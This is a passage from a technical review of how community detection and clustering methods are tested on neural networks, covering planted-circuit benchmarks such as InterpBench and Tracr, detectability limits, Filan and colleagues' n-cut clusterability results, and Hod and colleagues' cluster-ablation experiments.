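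InterpBench checked how realistic its networks are in two ways. First, it compared the distribution of weights in one layer. The InterpBench network's distribution was much closer to an ordinarily trained network's than the Tracr network's was. Second, it ran a circuit-finding method on all three kinds of network, ablated the parts the method rejected, and recorded how accuracy changed as the method became stricter. The InterpBench networks followed the ordinary ones more closely than the Tracr networks did. Neither check is enough to show that the networks are realistic for community detection, which depends on how the weights are arranged.

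The benchmark separated some circuit-finding methods that earlier tests had not. Each method ranks the network's connections by how likely they are to belong to the circuit, and its score is the chance that a connection in the circuit ranks above one outside it. ACDC, which cuts connections one at a time and keeps those that matter, clearly outperformed subnetwork probing, which learns which components to mask (p ≈ 0.0004). In previous comparisons, mostly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, the two had performed about equally well. ACDC was statistically indistinguishable from a refined version of edge attribution patching, which estimates the importance of every connection using gradients (measures of how sensitive the output is to small changes). The basic version performed poorly.

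This ranking may partly reflect how Gupta and colleagues made the networks. They noticed that the gradients were very small, possibly because training had continued until every swap gave the right result. Subnetwork probing and the basic version of edge attribution patching depend on gradients, so these methods might do better on ordinary networks.

### Planted groups that no algorithm can find

Even when the answer is certain, the connections may not contain enough information to recover it. Decelle, Krzakala and colleagues (2011), in *Phase transition in the detection of modules in sparse networks*, worked out where this happens for large graphs from a stochastic block model with q groups of equal size. Two nodes connect with probability c_in/N if they are in the same group and c_out/N if they are not, where N is the number of nodes. If nodes have c connections on average, many algorithms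 can recover the groups better than chance when

|c_in − c_out| > q√c

For two groups, this means that a node's average number of neighbours in its own group must exceed its average number in the other by more than √c. If nodes have four connections on average, more than three must be within the group, whereas if they have 100, just over 55 are enough. A node's number of connections also typically varies by about √c at random, and this variation hides any weaker preference for the node's own group.

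Below the threshold, a graph with two planted groups is essentially indistinguishable from a random graph with the same average number of connections. With more than four groups, there is also a narrow range in which the groups are detectable in principle but finding them seems computationally infeasible. An algorithm may still return groups that look convincing, as it may on any random graph.

The formula applies to sparse, unweighted graphs, while most neural network layers are dense and have weights of varying size. Density makes detection easier. For two groups of 2,000 nodes with a connection probability of 0.25 inside each group, *Universal Phase Transition in Community Detectability under a Stochastic Block Model* (2014) predicts that the groups remain detectable until the probability between them also reaches 0.25, when the groups no longer exist. A network in which an L1 penalty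 has removed most of the weights is closer to the sparse case. In a test on such a network, a method's failure counts against it only if the planted groups were strong enough to detect. The limit applies only to detection from the graph, so activations or ablations might still reveal the groups.

### Labels are not ground truth

On real-world networks, researchers usually score community detection against labels attached to the nodes, such as the factions in the karate club on which Newman tested his method. Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2016), in *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks*, argue that such labels are not ground truth. An algorithm may fail to match them because it is poor, but also because the labels have nothing to do with the connections, because they describe a different aspect of the network from the one the algorithm found, or because the network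 has no detectable communities.

Labels and communities can describe different aspects of a network, as they do in the karate club. Under a standard stochastic block model, there are two good ways to divide the club in half, either into its two factions or into leaders and followers. The division into leaders and followers fits the model better, so the model scores badly when its communities are compared with the factions. A version that allows for differences in how many friends people have gives a division closer to the factions and scores well. If the published labels had identified the club's officers instead, the ranking of the two models might have been reversed, even though the network was the same. The same problem arises when a researcher labels each neuron with the class that activates it most and then checks whether communities match the labels.

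Peel and colleagues also prove two theorems. The first is that a network does not determine its own ground truth, because different processes with different groups can generate the same graph. The second, a "no free lunch" theorem, is that every algorithm has the same average accuracy over all possible community detection problems, so an algorithm that does better on some networks must do worse on others.

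The second theorem is weaker than it sounds, because its average gives equal weight to every conceivable problem. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) respond to the corresponding theorems about supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples. They argue that almost all the datasets in such an average are highly complex, while real problems tend to produce simple ones. Peel and colleagues also accept that one algorithm may be best for a restricted class of networks. A good score on compiled transformers is therefore evidence about trained ones only to the extent that the two have similar structure.

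Labels are still useful as hypotheses. Peel and colleagues test whether a set of labels helps describe a network's connections better than shuffled copies of those labels. On artificial networks, this test could identify relevant labels even when the communities were too weak for any algorithm to find from the connections alone. So someone with a guess about a network's groups can check it when a search for them would fail.

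### Certainty against realism

The more certain researchers are of a test network's mechanism, the less the network resembles an ordinary trained one. Tracr's networks are fully understood but unrealistic, and even compressing them made their programs inexact. InterpBench's networks are more realistic, but zero ablation raises doubts about their circuits. Circuits that people have reverse-engineered in ordinary trained models are the most realistic and the least certain. When Gupta and colleagues measured the effects of components in GPT-2, some outside the published circuit had a larger effect than some inside it.

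Planting the answer only in the data does not avoid the trade-off, as the three planted networks showed. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example with images in which objects at the centre and at the edge were both supposed to matter. A trained network reached 100 per cent accuracy using only the objects at the edge, so scoring against the intended answer would penalise a correct explanation of this network. Zhang and colleagues therefore set the weights by hand in a 17-layer network that identifies the most common colour in an image.

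They defend such artificial tests by using them only to reject methods. Developers usually present a method for finding the important parts of an input as suitable for a whole class of networks, so a failure on one network in that class refutes the claim, however artificial the network is. Passing the test doesn't show that the method works on the others. Lindner and colleagues similarly call an evaluation on compiled networks "a minimum bar". This defense is good as long as the method is supposed to work on such networks. But a method might depend on a property that trained networks have and artificial ones lack, as Lindner and colleagues acknowledge, and the tiny gradients in InterpBench may be an example. A community detection algorithm designed for dense, overlapping representations could fail on a compiled network and still be useful.

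Another response is to add realistic complications one at a time. Zhang and colleagues gave their network extra channels that respond only to colours it was not designed to handle. These channels disturb the output, so the network behaves unpredictably on those colours, much as trained networks do on unfamiliar inputs. Lindner and colleagues suggest rotating a compiled network's residual stream so that its variables no longer line up with single dimensions. The variables would then be harder to spot, but the mechanism would still be known exactly.

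More recently, Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson (2026), in *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability*, generated data points in clusters whose sizes follow a power law, from very small to very large. Each cluster splits repeatedly into smaller ones, forming a tree. Every branch has a hidden variable, and these variables determine the values that a network learns to predict. The data share several properties with natural data that simpler synthetic datasets lack. They trained networks on the data and found that a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to the activations, could read out the hidden variables. But the known structure is again in the data, not in the network, and being able to read a variable from the activations doesn't show that the network uses it.

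### Scoring groups of neurons

Most of these systems were built to test other kinds of explanation. Gupta and colleagues scored circuit-finding methods, and Zhang and colleagues scored methods that identify important inputs. Jonas and Kording (2015) came closest to testing community extraction in their work on the chip, where they compared their groups with the engineers' schematics by inspection. For the mouse retina, they compared their groups with the cell types anatomists had identified, using the adjusted Rand index, which equals 1 when two groupings agree completely. Researchers could use the same index to score a partition of neurons against a known one.

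InterpBench would need changes to supply that known partition. Each of its networks has only one circuit, so the only division to recover is between components inside and outside that circuit. The components are also whole attention heads and MLP layers, and the benchmark doesn't specify which neurons within a layer belong together. Gupta and colleagues propose building networks with several circuits each, which would better suit a test of communities. Tracr already provides a known partition of neurons, because it merges separate blocks into one layer and each neuron comes from a known block. But the blocks write to separate dimensions of the residual stream, which would make them unusually easy to tell apart.

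## Are trained weights more clustered than chance?

Nobody knows the correct groups in an ordinary trained network, so researchers cannot score a partition of its neurons as they would in a planted test. They can still check the first of the four claims, non-randomness, by comparing the network with scrambled copies of itself. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan and colleagues did this for networks ranging from small digit classifiers to large image-recognition models. The paper replaced *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which used the same method on fewer kinds of network but included a dataset with much weaker results.

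### The normalised cut

Filan and colleagues treat absolute weights as edge strengths and score a partition by its normalised cut, or n-cut:

n-cut = sum over groups of [ strength of the edges leaving the group ÷ total degree of the group ]

A neuron's degree is now the sum of its edge strengths. A low n-cut means the groups are well separated. In the earlier graph of two triangles joined by a bridge, the bridge is the only edge leaving each triangle, and each triangle has a total degree of 7, so the n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7 = 0.286. Splitting off a single node of degree 2 instead gives 2/2 + 2/12 = 1.167, because dividing by degree usually gives tiny groups a high n-cut.

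The n-cut divided by the number of groups, k, is the average share of a group's connection weight that leaves the group. Filan and colleagues used 12 groups in their main experiments. If a graph with no structure were split at random into 12 equal groups, about 11/12 of each group's weight would leave it, so the n-cut would be about 11.

The n-cut is closely related to modularity, Q. When all groups have the same total degree, Q = 1 − (n-cut + 1)/k, which gives the same 0.357 as before for the two triangles. *Spectral methods for network community detection and graph partitioning* (Newman, 2013) shows that for two groups, an approximate algorithm for maximising Q is identical to the standard one for minimising the n-cut.

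Finding the lowest possible n-cut takes too long in large graphs, so Filan and colleagues approximate it with spectral clustering:

1. Put the edge strengths in a matrix A and the neurons' degrees on the diagonal of a matrix D, then calculate the normalised Laplacian, D⁻¹(D − A).
2. Find the k eigenvectors of this matrix with the smallest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, here one per neuron, that the matrix merely multiplies by a constant, its eigenvalue.
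3. Use each neuron's entries in the k eigenvectors as its coordinates.
4. Divide the resulting points into k groups with k-means, which alternates between assigning each point to the nearest of k centres and moving each centre to the average of its points.

In the ideal case, a graph consists of k disconnected parts. Exactly k eigenvalues are then zero, and all the neurons in a part can be given the same coordinates, so k-means separates the parts easily. If weak edges connect the parts, neurons in the same part have similar rather than identical coordinates. But von Luxburg (2007) warns in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* that nothing guarantees the result is close to the best partition. A high n-cut may therefore mean that the network has no clear groups or that the algorithm failed to find them.

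### Trained networks and their shuffled copies

Filan and colleagues distinguish absolute from relative clusterability. A network has higher absolute clusterability when its n-cut is lower. Its relative clusterability depends on how its n-cut compares with those of copies with weights shuffled within each layer. They made 50 shuffled copies of each small network, so a network with a lower n-cut than all 50 has a p-value of 1/51, just under 0.02.

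The first networks had four hidden layers of 256 units, with every unit connected to every unit in the next layer. They learned to classify handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or small pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST). After 20 passes through the data, training continued for another 20 with pruning, which gradually sets weights to zero until only 10 per cent remain. Some networks also had an L1 or L2 penalty, or dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step. The table shows averages over five training runs per condition on the digits.

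| Training | Pruned? | Trained n-cut | Shuffled n-cut | Runs below all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | No | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | No | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
| L1 | No | 9.06 | 6.50 | 0 of 5 |
| L2 | No | 9.64 | 9.39 | 1 of 5 |
| Plain | Yes | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | Yes | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| L1 | Yes | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| L2 | Yes | 8.34 | 8.60 | 3 of 5 |

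On the clothing images, every network was more clustered than chance, whether or not it was trained with dropout. However, the groups are weak. Even with dropout and pruning, about 70 per cent of a typical group's connection weight goes to neurons outside the group, compared with 77 per cent in the shuffled copies. If the groups had equal total degrees, Q would be about 0.22 for the trained networks and 0.15 for the shuffled copies. Both are below the range of 0.3 to 0.7 that Newman and Girvan found in networks with strong communities. The 2020 paper describes its trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

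Pruning lowered the n-cut by 1.14 in the plain networks and by 0.98 in their shuffled copies, so most of the improvement came from having fewer weights rather than from how they were arranged. Dropout had a clearer effect on the arrangement. It made networks more clusterable, possibly because it makes neurons redundant. One might have expected the opposite, since a neuron whose inputs are dropped at random should spread its weight over many of them.

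The number of groups mattered only when it was as low as two. With 4, 7 or 10 groups and 320 shuffles, at least 70% of the pruned networks had a lower n-cut than all their shuffled copies, but with two groups, none of the 40 networks did. This is probably because splitting a layered network in two gives the lowest n-cut when the early layers are separated from the late ones. That split cuts only one layer of weights, and shuffling within a layer doesn't change the layer's total weight.

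The results were less consistent on other data and architectures. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* also tested fully connected networks on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs, using four groups and 320 shuffles. Without dropout, only one of the ten networks had a lower n-cut than all its shuffled copies, and five had a higher n-cut than all of theirs. With dropout, nine of ten had a lower n-cut than all their copies. These networks classified only about 42 per cent of new images correctly, so they may not be typical of networks that have learned their task well. In the 2021 paper, Filan and colleagues used CIFAR-10 only to train convolutional networks.

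Small convolutional networks mostly failed the test. Before pruning, three of the 20 trained plainly or with dropout had a lower n-cut than all their copies, and none did after pruning. With an L2 penalty, all ten networks passed before pruning and none passed after it. A larger convolutional network, a version of VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, passed in five of five runs when dropout was combined with pruning, and in four of five when an L2 penalty was added. In all the other conditions together, one of 40 runs passed.

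### Tiny groups that distort the score

The strangest result in the table is for L1 with pruning, where the trained networks had an n-cut of 10.06 and their shuffled copies only 2.72. Taken literally, this means the shuffled networks were far more clustered than the trained ones.

*Understanding Regularized Spectral Clustering via Graph Conductance* (Zhang and Rohe, 2018) suggests a more likely explanation. Sparse random graphs contain many small sets of nodes connected to the rest by a single edge. If such a set has g nodes and no loops, its total degree is 2g − 1, so it adds only 1/(2g − 1) to the n-cut, or 1/9 for a set of five. Spectral clustering can therefore achieve a low score by cutting off these small sets, without finding any structure in the rest of the graph. An L1 penalty leaves few large weights. Training presumably concentrates these on useful neurons, whereas shuffling scatters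 them and creates many loosely attached sets.

Zhang and Rohe showed that such groups reflect noise. They removed a random half of the edges from each of 37 real networks, clustered what remained, and checked the groups against the removed edges. Some groups had no internal edges in the removed half. Adding a very weak edge between every pair of nodes largely fixed the problem, because it raises the penalty for separating a small set much more than the penalty for dividing the core.

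Filan and colleagues used the plain algorithm and had the same problem in trained networks. Some runs with an L2 penalty had an n-cut near zero because the algorithm had cut off small groups of neurons that were effectively disconnected from the rest. In these cases they retrained until the n-cut was well above zero, reasoning that the low value did not reflect most of the network.

That reasoning is sound, but the remedy meant selecting the L2 networks by their results. They apparently did not apply the same rule to the shuffled copies, since the copies of one set of L1-trained VGGs still averaged 0.74. The selection probably made L2 networks look less clusterable, so it doesn't inflate the main finding, but it makes the L2 figures hard to interpret. The L1 comparisons are not much better.

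### Models trained on ImageNet

Filan and colleagues also downloaded six networks already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Clustering was less stable in these networks, so they restarted k-means from 100 random positions instead of the usual ten. They compared each network with 100 shuffled copies.

| Model | Trained n-cut | Shuffled n-cut | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
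| VGG-16 | 7.800 | 8.213 | 0.01 |
| VGG-19 | 7.330 | 7.655 | 0.01 |
| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 | 0.01 |
| ResNet-34 | 6.318 | 6.375 | 0.01 |
| ResNet-50 | 4.125 | 4.185 | 0.01 |
| Inception-V3 | 2.906 | 2.938 | 0.02 |

All six trained networks were more clusterable than chance, but a reliable difference can still be small. The n-cuts of ResNet-50's shuffled copies had a standard deviation of only 0.001, so the trained network was about 60 standard deviations below their average. Yet the share of weight leaving a typical group was 34.4 per cent in the trained network and 34.9 per cent in the copies. Inception-V3 had the lowest n-cut of the six, probably because it is built from parallel branches, and shuffling its weights preserves nearly all of that advantage. Each model had only one trained version, so the results don't show how much clusterability varies between training runs.

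### Tasks with separable halves

If clusters arise because parts of a network compute different things independently, a task with separable parts should produce more clusters. Filan and colleagues tested this by squeezing two handwritten digits side by side into one image. In the "same" version, both halves showed the same digit, and the network had to identify it. In the "different" version, the two digits were chosen at random, and the correct answer was the last digit of their sum. A network can solve the "different" version by identifying each digit separately and combining the results at the end. They made equivalent tasks from the pictures of clothes, using each item's class number in place of the digit.

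| Task, after pruning | Trained n-cut | Shuffled n-cut | Runs below all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, same | 8.92 | 9.04 | 3 of 5 |
| Digits, different | 8.46 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Clothes, same | 8.45 | 8.80 | 4 of 5 |
| Clothes, different | 8.64 | 9.05 | 5 of 5 |

Filan and colleagues conclude that separable sub-tasks raised relative but not absolute clusterability. In absolute terms, the n-cut was lower for different digits but higher for different clothes. The gap between trained and shuffled networks widened in both cases, though only slightly for clothes. The "different" tasks were also harder, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of separability. Accuracy on new images fell from over 99 to 94 per cent for digits and from 95 to 72 per cent for clothes.

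The effect was stronger when networks had to calculate 512 polynomials in x and y, each a sum of terms from the same small set, such as x²y. All the pruned networks had lower n-cuts than their copies. With plain training, the average was 8.01 for the networks and 9.30 for the copies. This fits the idea that networks calculate shared terms somewhat separately and then add them up, but the n-cut can't show whether any cluster calculated a particular term.

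### What shuffling controls for

Shuffling keeps each layer's size and weight values, so neither can explain a difference in n-cut. But it changes each neuron's degree, the total strength of its connections. If training gives some neurons much stronger connections than others, shuffling evens out those differences, and the n-cut may change for that reason even if the trained network has no real groups.

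The usual chance model for Q avoids this problem by preserving every node's degree. Betzel (2020), in *Community detection in network neuroscience*, warns that different chance models generally lead to different communities. Filan and colleagues partly addressed the problem by also shuffling only the non-zero weights of pruned networks among themselves, so that each neuron kept its number of connections but not their total strength. The trained networks they examined were still more clusterable than these copies, which were more clusterable than fully shuffled ones. Both the positions and the sizes of the surviving weights therefore contribute to the clustering.

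### General results on community scores

Network scientists have found three problems with Q that might also affect the n-cut. One is the need for a random baseline, which applies directly to the n-cut. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral (2004), in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, consider a random graph of 200 nodes in which each pair has a 2 per cent chance of being connected. A random division into seven equal groups would put about eight edges inside each group, but the best division typically puts about 36 there, which gives a Q of roughly 0.49. Spectral clustering also searches for groupings that arise by chance, so comparing a network with shuffled copies is the right response.

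Many different partitions may also have high scores. *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* (Good, de Montjoye and Clauset, 2009) shows that in a network of k similar, sparsely connected groups, merging two of them lowers the score, Q, by at most 2/k². With 20 groups, that limit is 0.005, and there are at least 2¹⁹ (over half a million) ways to combine neighbouring groups. In the metabolic networks of three bacteria, high-scoring partitions differed even in their largest modules.

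Fixing the number of groups excludes some of these alternatives but not all. When spectral clustering has to divide the earlier ring of sixteen clusters into eight groups, the two ways of pairing neighbours have the same n-cut. Good and colleagues expect similar behaviour from other methods of finding modules. This doesn't undermine the comparison with shuffled copies, which concerns only the score, but the particular 12 groups the algorithm returns may be no better than other possible groupings. Filan and colleagues did not report whether the same neurons ended up together when they repeated the clustering, so their study offers little evidence that the groups are stable.

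The resolution limit applies least to spectral clustering. *Resolution limit in community detection* (Fortunato and Barthélemy, 2007) proves that maximising modularity, Q, can merge two groups joined by a single edge if each has fewer than about √(L/2) internal edges, where L is the number of edges in the whole graph. In a graph with 20,000 edges, the threshold is about 100. The merger happens because the algorithm can reduce the number of groups, which spectral clustering with a fixed k cannot do.

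But the researcher's choice of k also limits how small a module can be found. The digit networks have 1,818 neurons, counting inputs and outputs, so 12 groups contain about 150 each on average, and a module of ten neurons would probably be hidden inside a larger group. Tabatabaei, Coates and Rabbat (2011) point out in *GANC* that the number of groups with the best n-cut score need not be meaningful, so the n-cut doesn't help in choosing k. Qian and colleagues instead choose the number at which the gap between successive eigenvalues is largest.

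### From clustered weights to separate functions

The study gives good evidence that weights are more clustered than chance in the six ImageNet models and in fully connected networks trained on digits and clothes without weight penalties, but not in convolutional networks in general. Some of its experiments also show that clustering, even where it is real, implies little about function.

In one experiment, Filan and colleagues trained networks on images of random noise with random labels. With 60,000 images, the networks learned nothing, and after pruning they were no more clusterable than their shuffled copies. With 3,000 images, networks without dropout memorised every label, and all ten had lower n-cuts than all their copies. Their average was 8.75, against 9.15 for the copies, close to the digit networks' 8.88 and 9.18. Clustering therefore develops when a network fits its data, not merely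 because training changes the weights. But random noise has no strokes or shapes for a cluster to detect, so a network can be as clusterable as a digit classifier without having any meaningful sub-tasks to divide among its clusters.

Another experiment tested whether clusters specialise in different kinds of input. If they did, a network trained on both digits and pictures of vertical lines to count should be more clusterable than one trained on either alone. With plain training and pruning, the mixed network's n-cut was 7.96, between 7.36 for lines and 8.88 for digits. This result doesn't support specialisation, though Filan and colleagues caution that the line images are artificial.

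Equally accurate networks can also differ greatly in clusterability. Before training some networks, Filan and colleagues randomly gave each hidden neuron one of ten tags, then strengthened the weights between neurons with the same tag and weakened the rest. After training and pruning, these networks had an n-cut of 5.75 on the digits, compared with 8.88 for networks without this step. Both kinds were about 98 per cent accurate.

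Rescaling neurons in a ReLU network can change the n-cut without changing the function the network computes. Suppose a neuron receives connections with a total strength of 4 from one cluster and sends connections with a total strength of 4 to another. Rescaling by a factor of 10 can change these strengths to 40 and 0.4, so the neuron appears to belong to the first cluster. The opposite rescaling would make it appear to belong to the second. Filan and colleagues corrected for this when they trained networks to have a low n-cut, but their main comparisons use the trained weights without this correction. To learn what a cluster does, researchers have to run the network and intervene, for example by removing the cluster.

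## Removing clusters from image classifiers

Hod and colleagues, largely the same team that compared trained networks with their shuffled copies, later removed clusters from running networks and measured the damage. This step was needed because finding clusters helps people understand a network if the clusters perform different sub-tasks, but otherwise it is unclear why they matter, as Filan (2024) explains in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*.

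### Importance and coherence

Hod and colleagues call a network locally specialised if particular groups of neurons perform sub-tasks that a person could understand. Judging whether a sub-task is understandable takes a person, so they looked for signs that a computer could measure. They began with an ideal modular network, in which every sub-task is necessary and each group performs a single sub-task that no other group performs. Removing any group from this network would reduce the network's accuracy, since no other group could take over. Hod and colleagues call this property importance. They call a second property coherence, meaning that the neurons in a group would tend to respond to the same features of the input.

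To measure importance, they set all the weights into and out of a group's neurons to zero and record the drop in accuracy on test images. They measure coherence in three ways:

- The class range is the largest drop in accuracy for any class minus the smallest. A group that the network needs mainly for recognising ships would have a wide range.
- The visualisation score shows how strongly a single image can excite the whole group. The researchers adjust an image's pixels step by step to maximise the sum of the neurons' absolute activations, measured before the ReLU function. A high score suggests that the neurons respond to related features.
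- The output entropy shows how widely the network spreads its probabilities over the classes when it processes that image. A low entropy suggests that the group is linked to one class.

An ideal module would be important and coherent, but a group of neurons can have both properties without being a module. Hod and colleagues acknowledge that importance and coherence may not be reliable signs of a sub-task people could understand.

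### Comparing each cluster with 19 random groups

Hod and colleagues tested small fully connected and convolutional networks trained on digits, a VGG trained on CIFAR-10, and three networks pretrained on ImageNet. They used spectral clustering to divide the smaller networks into 16 clusters and the ImageNet networks into 32. They clustered neurons by either weights or correlations between activations, across either the whole network or one layer at a time. Neurons at different depths tend to represent different things, so the researchers split any cluster that spanned several layers and tested the part in each layer separately.

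They compared each of these parts with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. If the cluster did more damage than all 19, it received a percentile p of 0.025, and if it did less than all of them, it received 0.975. The Fisher statistic combines the percentiles of a network's n clusters:

Fisher statistic = −(1/n) × sum over the clusters of ln p

A first place adds 3.69 to the sum and a last place adds 0.03, so the statistic mainly reflects how many clusters rank near the top. If all 20 ranks are equally common, as expected by chance, the statistic equals 0.98.

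The effect measure compares amounts of damage instead of ranks. If x is the damage from removing a cluster and μ is the average damage from removing its random groups, the effect measure is the average of 2x/(x + μ) over all the clusters. It equals 1 when removing each cluster does as much damage as removing its random groups does on average, and it can't exceed 2.

The Fisher statistic and the effect measure can disagree when clusters vary a lot. Suppose half of a network's clusters do twice as much damage as the average random group and rank first, while the other half do no damage and rank last. The Fisher statistic is (3.69 + 0.03)/2 = 1.86, far above chance. The effect measure is (1.33 + 0)/2 = 0.67, well below 1, even though the clusters do as much damage on average as the random groups. The formula adds only 0.33 for a cluster that does twice the random damage but subtracts 1 for a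 cluster that does none. An effect measure below 1 can therefore come from either variation between clusters or low damage overall.

### Important clusters and unimportant ones

The table shows the accuracy results when Hod and colleagues clustered the whole network at once. The first three rows are averages over five training runs.

| Network | Weights: Fisher | Weights: effect | Activations: Fisher | Activations: effect |
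|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 2.13 | 1.123 | 1.46 | 0.883 |
| Small convolutional, digits | 1.29 | 0.837 | 1.73 | 1.078 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.682 | 1.40 | 0.926 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.205 | 1.89 | 1.129 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.926 | 1.30 | 0.979 |

VGG-16 with weight-based clusters gave the strongest result, an effect measure of 1.205. If every cluster exceeds random groups by the same proportion, this means that removing a cluster does about 50 per cent more damage than removing a random group. The CIFAR-10 VGG is more like the invented example. More of its clusters ranked near the top than chance would produce, but its effect measure was only 0.682. Hod and colleagues take this combination to mean that the partition contains some specialised groups, although the typical group matters only as much as a random one, or less.

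Of the 20 pairings of a network with a clustering method, counting the layer-by-layer versions, 19 had a Fisher statistic significantly above chance, but only five had an effect measure clearly above 1. Four of those five involved VGG-16. Using 8 or 12 clusters instead of 16 in the CIFAR-10 VGG gave the same pattern.

Weight-based clusters did about as well as activation-based ones. Hod and colleagues found this somewhat unexpected, because the weights contain no information about how the network responds to images. This is the study's best evidence that the arrangement of weights is related to function. But the random groups matched the clusters only in layer and size. If clustering tends to gather neurons with unusually strong connections, removing a cluster would disturb the network more than removing random neurons, regardless of what the cluster computes.

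### Coherent features, but not classes

Hardly any clusters specialised in particular classes. In all 20 pairings, the effect measure for the class range was below 1, which means that removing a cluster typically affected classes more evenly than removing a random group. In VGG-16, removing a weight-based cluster did more damage overall than removing random neurons, but the damage was more even across classes (effect measure 0.790, Fisher statistic 0.49). The exception was the CIFAR-10 VGG with weight-based clusters, where a few clusters affected some classes much more than others, though most did not (effect measure 0.407, Fisher statistic 2.12). Output entropy also gave little sign of specialised clusters, with a Fisher statistic of at most 1.23.

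The visualisation scores were more positive, with results significantly above chance in 15 of 20 pairings, including all eight for VGG-16 and VGG-19 but none of the four for the small convolutional network. In the two large VGGs, the effect measures of 1.04 to 1.10 correspond to scores roughly 9 to 22 per cent higher than those of random groups. The largest effect, 1.379, came from activation-based clusters in the CIFAR-10 VGG. This is partly to be expected, since the algorithm had grouped neurons whose activations rose and fell together, and these should be easier to excite with one image. Weight-based clusters don't have this advantage, so their scores, though smaller, are better evidence.

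Hod and colleagues conclude that the clusters tend to perform coherent sub-tasks that are not specific to a class. They illustrate this with fully connected networks trained on the earlier task of adding two digits shown side by side. Almost all the first-layer clusters responded mainly to one half of the image, and did so more clearly than random groups. Responding to the left half is a plausible part of reading the left digit, but it could also just mean that a cluster's neurons are connected most strongly to the pixels on the left.

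The visualisation score shows that some image excites the cluster's neurons together, but not what they detect in ordinary images or how later layers use their activity. The lesions show that some groups matter more than expected by chance, but do not provide the double dissociation that would support functional separation, at least between classes.

### What damage can hide

A group of neurons can look unimportant if other neurons can compensate for its loss. *Inner Information Analysis Algorithm for Deep Neural Network Based on Community* (Lan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) provides an example, although it presents the result differently. Its method, InnerSightNet, groups the neurons in each layer with a mixture model much like the one Watanabe and colleagues used. Lan and colleagues applied it to a network that distinguished cats from dogs with 98.7 per cent accuracy, using 224 convolutional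 channels in three layers, and labelled one community in each layer as noise. Switching these off one at a time left accuracy at 98.5, 98.7 and 98.8 per cent, so each seemed dispensable. But when they switched off all three, accuracy fell to 93.6 per cent. If the separate effects had added up, the loss would have been about 0.1 percentage points instead of 5.1. The "noise" communities probably did contribute to accuracy, and the rest of the network could compensate for losing any one of them.

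Researchers have studied the same problem in language models. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes how later components adjust after an ablation, so the behaviour partly survives and the removed component seems less important than it was. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) concludes that a negative ablation result is not, by itself, evidence that a component is unimportant. One remedy is to remove components in combination, as in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), which scores a possible backup by how much more its removal matters once the primary components are gone. Hod and colleagues removed one group at a time, so some of the groups that seemed unimportant may have had backups.

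Redundancy can also make a cluster look more important than a random group. Neurons that do the same job tend to have similar weights and activations, so the algorithm may put them all in one cluster. Removing that cluster then removes every copy, while removing a random group usually leaves a few in place. Hod and colleagues acknowledge that such a cluster would be less interesting than one whose neurons work together on a more complex sub-task.

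The paper gives two reasons to doubt that redundancy is the whole explanation. First, activation-based clustering should be better at finding redundant neurons, but its clusters were not reliably more important or coherent. Second, training the CIFAR-10 VGG without dropout or an L2 penalty should reduce redundancy, yet the paper reports that many of the measures were higher. The second argument is hard to assess because the paper prints the same figures for these networks' lesion and visualisation results, so at least one set must be wrong. If the figures belong to the visualisations, the Fisher statistics for activation-based clusters fell from 2.34 and 2.67 to 1.48 and 1.76, which would suggest that redundancy explained part of their coherence.

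### Damage from the removal itself

Removal can also exaggerate a group's importance through spoofing, which is harm caused by the replacement value. Setting the weights to zero has the same effect on later layers as zero ablation. A ReLU neuron often outputs zero, so fixing one neuron at zero may be harmless, but the neurons in a cluster might never all output zero at once. Comparing clusters with random groups helps because removing a random group also puts the network in an unnatural state, though the two states need not be equally unnatural. For example, training with dropout prepares a network to lose random neurons but not whole clusters.

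*Beyond receptive fields* (2026) compares ablating a component with training the same architecture from scratch without it. In networks that label the items in a sequence, ablation consistently produced a larger loss. The remaining weights had adapted to a network that included the component, whereas a network trained without it learned to get much of the missing information from its normalisation layers. Retraining shows whether a network needs the component to do the task, but explaining a particular trained network requires knowing whether that network uses it, which only an intervention on the network itself can show.

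The loss of accuracy after removing a group does not settle what the group computes, as with the group that might detect either dogs or fur. In a digit classifier, Lan and colleagues found a community whose removal reduced accuracy by 2.73 percentage points for the digit 1, 3.00 for 2 and 5.35 for 3. They concluded that the community detects vertical line segments, partly because a map of the pixels that affected it seemed consistent with this. A 3 usually has no vertical line, so they suggested that its upper and lower arcs form an implicit vertical connection. The community might instead detect something else that these digits share, such as a stroke in a certain position. The accuracy losses fit either description, and Lan and colleagues did not report a test on new shapes that could distinguish between them.

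### Screening for groups worth studying

Hod and colleagues describe their method as a way to screen networks for groups of neurons that deserve closer study. They say it was not designed to identify a group's sub-task or its relationship to other groups. This is a reasonable defence of the method, since screening can be useful without being conclusive. Filan concedes that not all the groups they found were both important and coherent.

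Screening is also difficult because the significance tests apply to a network's clusters taken together, while someone looking for a module has to choose particular ones. If a researcher compares each cluster with 19 random groups, a group chosen at random has a one in 20 chance of ranking first, so a network with hundreds of clusters will have many false alarms. Before studying a promising cluster in detail, they would want to compare it with many more random groups and check that it also stands out on new images.

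### Baselines in later work

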